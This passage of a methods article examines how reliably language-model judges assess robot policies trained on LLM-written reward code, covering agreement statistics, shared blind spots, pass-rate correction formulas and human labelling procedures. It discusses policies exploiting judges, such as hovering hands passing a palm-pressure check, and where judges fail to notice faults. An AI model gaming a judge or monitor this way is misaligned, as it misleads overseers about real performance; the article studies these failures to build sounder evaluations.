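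Both methods judged the same runs, so the number of real successes must have been between 116 and 135. The minimum is the 116 that ZeroGUI correctly accepted, and the maximum is the 85 that WebJudge accepted plus the 50 at most that it missed.

| | WebJudge | ZeroGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 90.0% | 76.6% |
| F1 | 77.3% | 66.5% |
| Successes accepted | 85 | 116 |
| Successes rejected | 31 to 50 | 0 to 19 |
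| Failures accepted | 0 to 19 | 98 to 117 |
| Failures rejected | 365 | 267 |

These counts assume that both F1 scores treat success as the positive class and that the experts' labels were the same for both methods. If so, about half of the runs that ZeroGUI approved were failures. At most 18% of the runs that WebJudge approved were failures, but it missed at least a quarter of the real successes. A judge that rejected every run would be useless, yet it would have agreed with the experts 73% to 77% of the time, about as often as ZeroGUI did.

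In a refinement loop, accepting a failure is usually worse than rejecting a success, because a rejected success may lead to another training run, while an accepted failure can end the search with a bad reward. A builder should therefore ask for the judge's precision, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of good policies and 10% of bad ones, had a precision of 69% when a fifth of the policies were good. If only 5% were good, as might happen early in training, its precision would be 32%.

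The 90% agreement may also be slightly too high, because the experts checked the judges' verdicts instead of labelling the runs independently, and people may be inclined to accept a plausible verdict. Bu and colleagues also tested a model that judged whether single actions had worked. It agreed with people 90.6% of the time and had an F1 score of 90.4%. These figures are probably close because the sample contained similar numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

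Rules written by people are imperfect too. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts review 1,302 web agent trajectories and found that the usual rule-based checks tended to underreport success. So when a model judge accepts a run that a success flag rejects, the flag may be wrong. The experts also recorded side effects and needless repetition, which a simple check of the final state can easily miss. In the package task, a crushed box would be a side effect.

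### From text answers to robot behaviour

None of these studies tested a generator and a judge in a loop that writes reward code for a robot, so their numbers don't apply directly. How much the findings apply depends on the kind of error.

The evidence on shared mistakes applies most directly to interpreting the stated objective, since this is a language task for both models. Multiple-choice tests may understate the problem, because two models that both get a four-option question wrong can still choose different answers. The phrase "keeping both hands on it" has perhaps two likely readings, contact and closeness. If the designer means contact and both models get it wrong, they will almost certainly choose the same wrong reading. The size of the problem then depends on how often the judge misreads a phrase that the generator has misread.

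Self-preference is less likely to carry over when the judge sees only a video or a list of measurements. A robot's movements depend on the physics and the training as well as the reward code, so they reveal little, if anything, about which model wrote the code. The story selections revealed more about the model that made them, yet blind judges showed no preference for their own on average. Self-preference becomes a risk again when the judge also reads the reward code.

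Text studies provide the least evidence about errors of perception. A judge's ability to tell whether a palm is touching a box or hovering two centimetres away depends on the camera angle, image resolution and choice of frames. The computer-use results are more relevant, but a screenshot often displays the outcome in words, such as a saved file's name. A simulated robot seldom shows the outcome as clearly, so a judge that reaches 90% on screenshots could do much worse when assessing contact forces.

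A direct test would use two models as generators and have both judge every trained policy. People would label the same policies without seeing either model's verdict. The test would then compare how often each judge approves policies that people reject.

| Faulty policies approved | Trained on A's code | Trained on B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots: judge A | 40% | 30% |
| Shared blind spots: judge B | 30% | 40% |
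| One lenient judge: judge A | 40% | 40% |
| One lenient judge: judge B | 20% | 20% |

These numbers are invented. In the first pair of rows, each judge lets through more faults that came from its own code, so swapping judges would catch some of them. In the second pair, judge A approves too much, whichever model wrote the reward. A test with only one generator couldn't distinguish these cases.

Reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 30% would take roughly 350 faulty policies per judge if each judge assessed a separate set. Having both judges assess the same policies should reduce that number, and changing the judge requires no new training runs. But training even a hundred humanoid policies takes a lot of compute, so a first test would probably have to use simpler robots. The test would also miss faults that both models share, unless the people labelling the videos could see them.

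## Checking the judge against evidence it did not produce

A builder can use a smaller experiment to decide how far to trust one judge on one task. A person can label about a hundred recordings of the robot in an afternoon. Comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts shows how often the judge approves bad behaviour and rejects good behaviour. The labels are useful only if they cover the kinds of failure the current policy produces.

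### A procedure

1. Write the pass criteria before the first run. For the package task, an episode might pass if the package ends within 10 centimetres of the mark, both palms press on it during at least 90% of the steps in which it moves, and the force on it stays below a limit that the designer sets. The policy passes if at least 90% of its episodes do. Someone who writes the criteria after watching the first videos may settle for whatever the robot already does.

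2. Have people label trajectories from the current policy. The episodes should be a random sample, and the labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. This takes less time than builders might expect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, needed about 30 hours per model to check roughly 2,100 short videos, or about 50 seconds each. At that pace, 120 recordings take less than two hours, which is little beside the hundreds of GPU hours that the Reward Design Agent (RDA) spends on a humanoid task.

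3. Include known failures. A random sample may contain no hovering hands at all, so the builder should collect throws, chest shoves and hovering hands from earlier rounds, or train a policy on deliberately faulty code to produce them. These belong in a separate set. If they were mixed into the random sample, a large number of obvious failures would make the judge look better than it is.

4. Measure the judge's error rates separately on good and bad behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of good episodes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad episodes that it rejects. A single agreement figure can hide a poor specificity when most episodes are good.

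5. Hold back one check that never influences which reward function wins. It could be a set of fresh episodes for a person to label at the end.

6. Label new episodes as the policy changes, since the lunar lander judge failed on behaviour that its initial check hadn't covered.

7. Set a stopping rule. It should limit the number of rounds and the number of attempts at the held-back check, and it should stop the search if the judge's score rises while an outside measure falls.

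Researchers can easily end up without a held-back check. In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to operate websites. The model that supplied the training reward, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, also scored the agents on two of the three web benchmarks. Training raised the agents' average scores by 19, 10 and 5 percentage points on the benchmark that covered the training sites, but changed them by +8, +3 and −3 on the benchmark with reference answers.

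The smaller gains elsewhere don't prove that the agents learned to get the judge's approval, because agents that had practised on the training sites would normally improve less on other sites. A check independent of the judge on the training sites would have helped to separate the two explanations. Wu and colleagues compared the judge with people on 100 trajectories and found 88.3% exact agreement, but they don't report how many of the disagreements were failed episodes that the judge approved.

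### Correcting the pass rate

With both error rates, a builder can estimate the true pass rate from the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests. (This is a different group from the one behind RDA.) The judge's approvals include good episodes that it accepts correctly and bad ones that it accepts by mistake:

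observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the logs show that the judge passes 80% of episodes, and its sensitivity is 0.95. The true pass rate then depends on the judge's specificity. If its specificity is 0.60, the true pass rate is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. If it is 0.30, the true pass rate is 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%.

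Specificity can fall this far during a single search. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of episodes in which the robot stalls or kicks the package, but only 10% of those in which its hands hover. If hovering makes up three eighths of the failures, specificity is 0.60. The generator then fixes many of the stalls and kicks, because the judge reports them, and hovering rises to three quarters of the remaining failures. Specificity is now 0.30, although the judge hasn't changed.

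The correction therefore assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled episodes and the new ones, but the share of good episodes can differ between the two sets. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, several other corrections became biased when that share changed. The researchers suggest estimating separate error rates for different groups of cases. For a robot, that could mean a separate specificity for each kind of failure.

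With a specificity of 0.10, the formula gives an impossible result of −200%, because a judge that accepts 90% of bad episodes and 95% of good ones couldn't have passed only 80% overall. A result like this means that either the labelled failures are unlike the current ones or there are too few labels. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts good and bad episodes equally often, so its pass rate can't be used to estimate the share of good episodes.

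### How many labels are enough

The error rates come from a sample, so the corrected rate needs a margin of error. Its approximate variance is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the judge's pass rate over n episodes and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ labelled bad episodes, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ labelled good ones. The next table uses 1,000 judged episodes and 60 labels of each kind, with Lee, Zeng and colleagues' adjustments for small samples.

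| | Specificity 0.60 | Specificity 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected pass rate | 73% | 40% |
| 95% confidence interval | 63% to 85% | 12% to 73% |

With the weaker judge, the result is almost useless. Judging more episodes hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 120 labels. Even with unlimited judged episodes, the margin of error for the better judge would only shrink from 11 points to 10.

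If a person labelled 120 random episodes and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 8 points in the first case and 9 in the second. So for a single policy, using the judge makes the estimate worse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge does better than human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the judge does better only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

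A judge is more worthwhile when one set of labels can serve many policies. RDA trains 40 policies in a humanoid search, and labelling 120 episodes of each would mean watching 4,800 recordings. But the judge's error rates are more likely to change over 40 policies than over one. A sensible compromise is to use the judge to shortlist policies and human labels to assess the one finally selected.

A judge that catches every labelled failure may still miss others. If it catches all 60, its true miss rate could still be about 5%, because a judge with that miss rate would catch 60 in a row 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If only six of the 60 show hovering hands, the judge could be missing as many as 39% of hovering episodes, so the builder needs enough labelled examples of each fault that matters.

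### Watching the result instead of reading the code

Giving the same judge different evidence can greatly change its accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this with SimuScene, a benchmark in which language models write code to animate a physical scene, such as a ball leaving a ramp. A judge answers at least four true-or-false questions about each animation, and the animation passes only if every answer is "true".

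The model Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct judged 2,136 animations twice, once from their videos and once from their code alone. Two people also labelled the videos and discussed the cases where they disagreed.

| | Judge sees the video | Judge sees only the code |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 87.8% | 69.1% |
| Good animations accepted | 613 of 765 (80%) | 266 of 765 (35%) |
| Bad animations rejected | 1,263 of 1,371 (92%) | 1,209 of 1,371 (88%) |

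In Wang and colleagues' results, the judge's bigger problem without the video was excessive strictness. It rejected 347 more good animations than it did with the video, and accepted 54 more bad ones. Wang and colleagues emphasise the opposite risk, that a judge reading code may be too optimistic about programs that look right. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people 64% of the time, not much less than the judge without the video did. Some of the strictness may come from two extra questions in the code-only version, which asked whether the code would run and whether it would save a video, since each gave the judge another chance to reject.

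This is fairly strong evidence for showing the judge what happened, because the model and the main questions stayed the same. Video also slows training. When Wang and colleagues trained models with each kind of judge, an average training step took 579 seconds with video and 296 without.

Some faults are still hard to see on video. Of 252 disagreements between the video judge and people, 19% involved movement outside the frame and 6% involved whether objects were touching or suspended. The second figure would probably be higher in a task that depends on contact, such as keeping both hands on a package.

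The results also show that a correction can make an estimate worse when it is applied to a new generator's output. The animations in the table came from DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, and 81.5% of its programs produced a playable video. The published rates imply that the video judge passed 13.6% of those videos and people passed 19.4%. Correcting the judge's rate with the error rates from the table gives 8%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected 13.6%.

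The judge was evidently stricter with the smaller model's animations. This did not show in its overall agreement with people, which was 88.7%, slightly higher than before. A builder who measured the judge on one generator and then switched to another would need to label new examples to notice the change.

### Choosing an outside check

A wrong approval can come from a shared misreading, missing evidence, self-preference or selection, and no single check deals with all four.

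| Check | Main cost | Cause of error it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another developer | More model calls | Self-preference, some misreadings | Wording that misleads both judges, missing evidence |
| Contact forces or another camera angle | Extra logging, perhaps repeated episodes | Missing evidence | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| State-based test | Time to write and test a condition | Misreadings of measurable requirements | Anything the condition doesn't cover |
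| Active probing of the environment | Extra episodes, but no new training | Missing evidence, especially about unusual conditions | Faults that the probe doesn't provoke |
| Human rankings | Hours of watching | Misreadings, forgotten requirements | Faults that the recording doesn't show |

The table leaves out selection because it depends on how the builder uses a check. Any of the five checks can reveal that the winner's score was inflated, provided the loop didn't use that check to choose the winner.

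A judge from another developer is the easiest check to add, but models from different developers still share many mistakes, so its disagreement is more informative than its agreement. Wang and colleagues had three models vote on each video during training and used a fourth for testing, though it came from the same Qwen family as one of the three. People passed more of the trained model's animations than the test judge did, which is better evidence that training hadn't merely exploited the judges.

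Contact forces are a better choice for hovering hands. A physics simulator already calculates the forces between objects to move them, so the builder usually only needs to record those forces. A model can then read them, or a program can compare them with a threshold.

The threshold version is a state-based test, like a success flag. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss similar tests for agents that operate computers, such as checking whether a form contains the right entries. They consider these tests easier to audit than preference labels, but don't assume the tests are complete or impossible to game. A robot could pass a palm-pressure test by resting both palms on the package while pushing with its chest.

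Active probing could expose that trick. The builder can rerun the policy with collisions between the hands and the package switched off. If the package still reaches the mark, something other than the hands was moving it. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the robot may have lost its balance. The builder can also move the package's starting point.

### Asking people to rank the behaviour

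People can also replace the judge inside the loop. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes six reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each. A person then watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. The model receives the reward functions for those two agents, along with records of how their terms changed during training, and writes six more.

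Five rounds require 49 comparisons. Each round takes nine: five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the rest. Choosing among the five round winners takes another four.

Yu, Tan and colleagues first replaced the person with a program that chose using the true task score, which the language model was never given. On nine tasks, the results were comparable to those of Eureka, which gives the model that score. Even with 15,000 comparisons, older methods that learn a reward from comparisons without a language model did worse on seven of the tasks and tied on the other two.

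On five tasks, real people's choices improved the final score by a reported average of 18.4% over generating the same number of reward functions without feedback, compared with 27.4% for the program. The quadcopter task inflates both averages because its scores are close to zero, so a small change becomes a large percentage. On the other four tasks, people's choices improved the score by about 9% and the program's by about 21%. The human trials also used a newer model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, so some of the gain may not come from the feedback.

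The more relevant result comes from making a humanoid jump like a person, a task with no obvious formula. A common solution was to lift one leg and push off with the other. With human feedback, the robot learned to bend both legs and jump, and a clear majority of 20 viewers preferred this jump to that of a version trained without feedback.

Human judges also need adequate evidence. Yu, Tan and colleagues left a robot dog out of the human trials because viewers couldn't tell from the videos whether it was following its movement commands. Someone watching the package robot from behind might also be unable to tell what its hands are doing.

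Rankings can also be used to test the judge or the reward code. Picking the best and worst of six videos establishes the order of nine pairs, so five rounds provide 45 pairs from the policies that the loop is actually producing. Muslimani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a measure of how well a reward function agrees with human rankings, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

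σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) ).

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the reward's ranking and the person's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The reward's ranking uses discounted returns, so the coefficient can detect a problem that depends on the discount factor, such as hovering beside the lock.

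Suppose the designer prefers the careful push to the chest shove, the throw and the two-handed ram, and considers those three equally bad. The distance reward gives them −14, −14, −10 and −6 respectively. It agrees with the designer on no pairs and disagrees on two, since the throw and the ram both outscore the push. One pair is tied only under the reward and three are tied only for the designer, so

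σ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 5) = −0.52.

This is a clear warning that required no new training. A high coefficient is less conclusive because, as in CARD's ordering test, ranking one bad behaviour at the top barely lowers the score. For example, a reward that matches a person's ranking of 20 behaviours, except that it puts the worst one first, still scores 0.8.

A good score on one task is also weak evidence of a good score on another. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used the coefficient to compare learned rewards with the simulator's own. One existing method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88 on a running task but 0.35 on making a humanoid stand. Because the simulator's reward is the standard in this comparison, the coefficient can't reveal faults in that reward.

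### Accept, revise or ask a person

For the package robot, the builder might use the judge and the force measurements in every round and keep human labels for the final check. A person would watch 60 new episodes of the winning policy, with varied starting positions, and the policy would pass if no more than two failed. A pass would support a failure rate below about 10%, which matches the criterion set before the first run.

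This test is strict and would usually reject a policy that fails only 5% of the time. A builder who finds it too strict should label more episodes, not just allow more failures. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A policy that fails 10% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of five such policies passes is 23%. The stopping rule might therefore allow two attempts and then require the designer to review the stated objective.

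The figures in the next table are invented. Each column gives the share of episodes that passed.

| What the robot mostly does | Judge | Both palms press | Force within limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoves with its chest | 12% | 5% | 98% | Revise the reward code, because the judge and the measurements agree on the fault. |
| Shoves with its chest while its hands hover | 94% | 3% | 97% | Ask a person whether hovering counts. If not, reword the objective and measure the judge's error rates again. |
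| Rams the package with both hands | 96% | 97% | 20% | Revise the objective to mention damage, then the reward code. |
| Pushes carefully, but the judge often objects | 55% | 95% | 99% | Ask a person whether the judge is too strict or has noticed a fault that the measurements miss. |
| Pushes well in a posture that nobody has labelled | 91% | 94% | 98% | Ask a person to label a sample, because the judge's known error rates may not apply. |
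| Pushes carefully in a familiar posture | 93% | 95% | 99% | Accept if no more than two of the 60 fresh episodes fail. |
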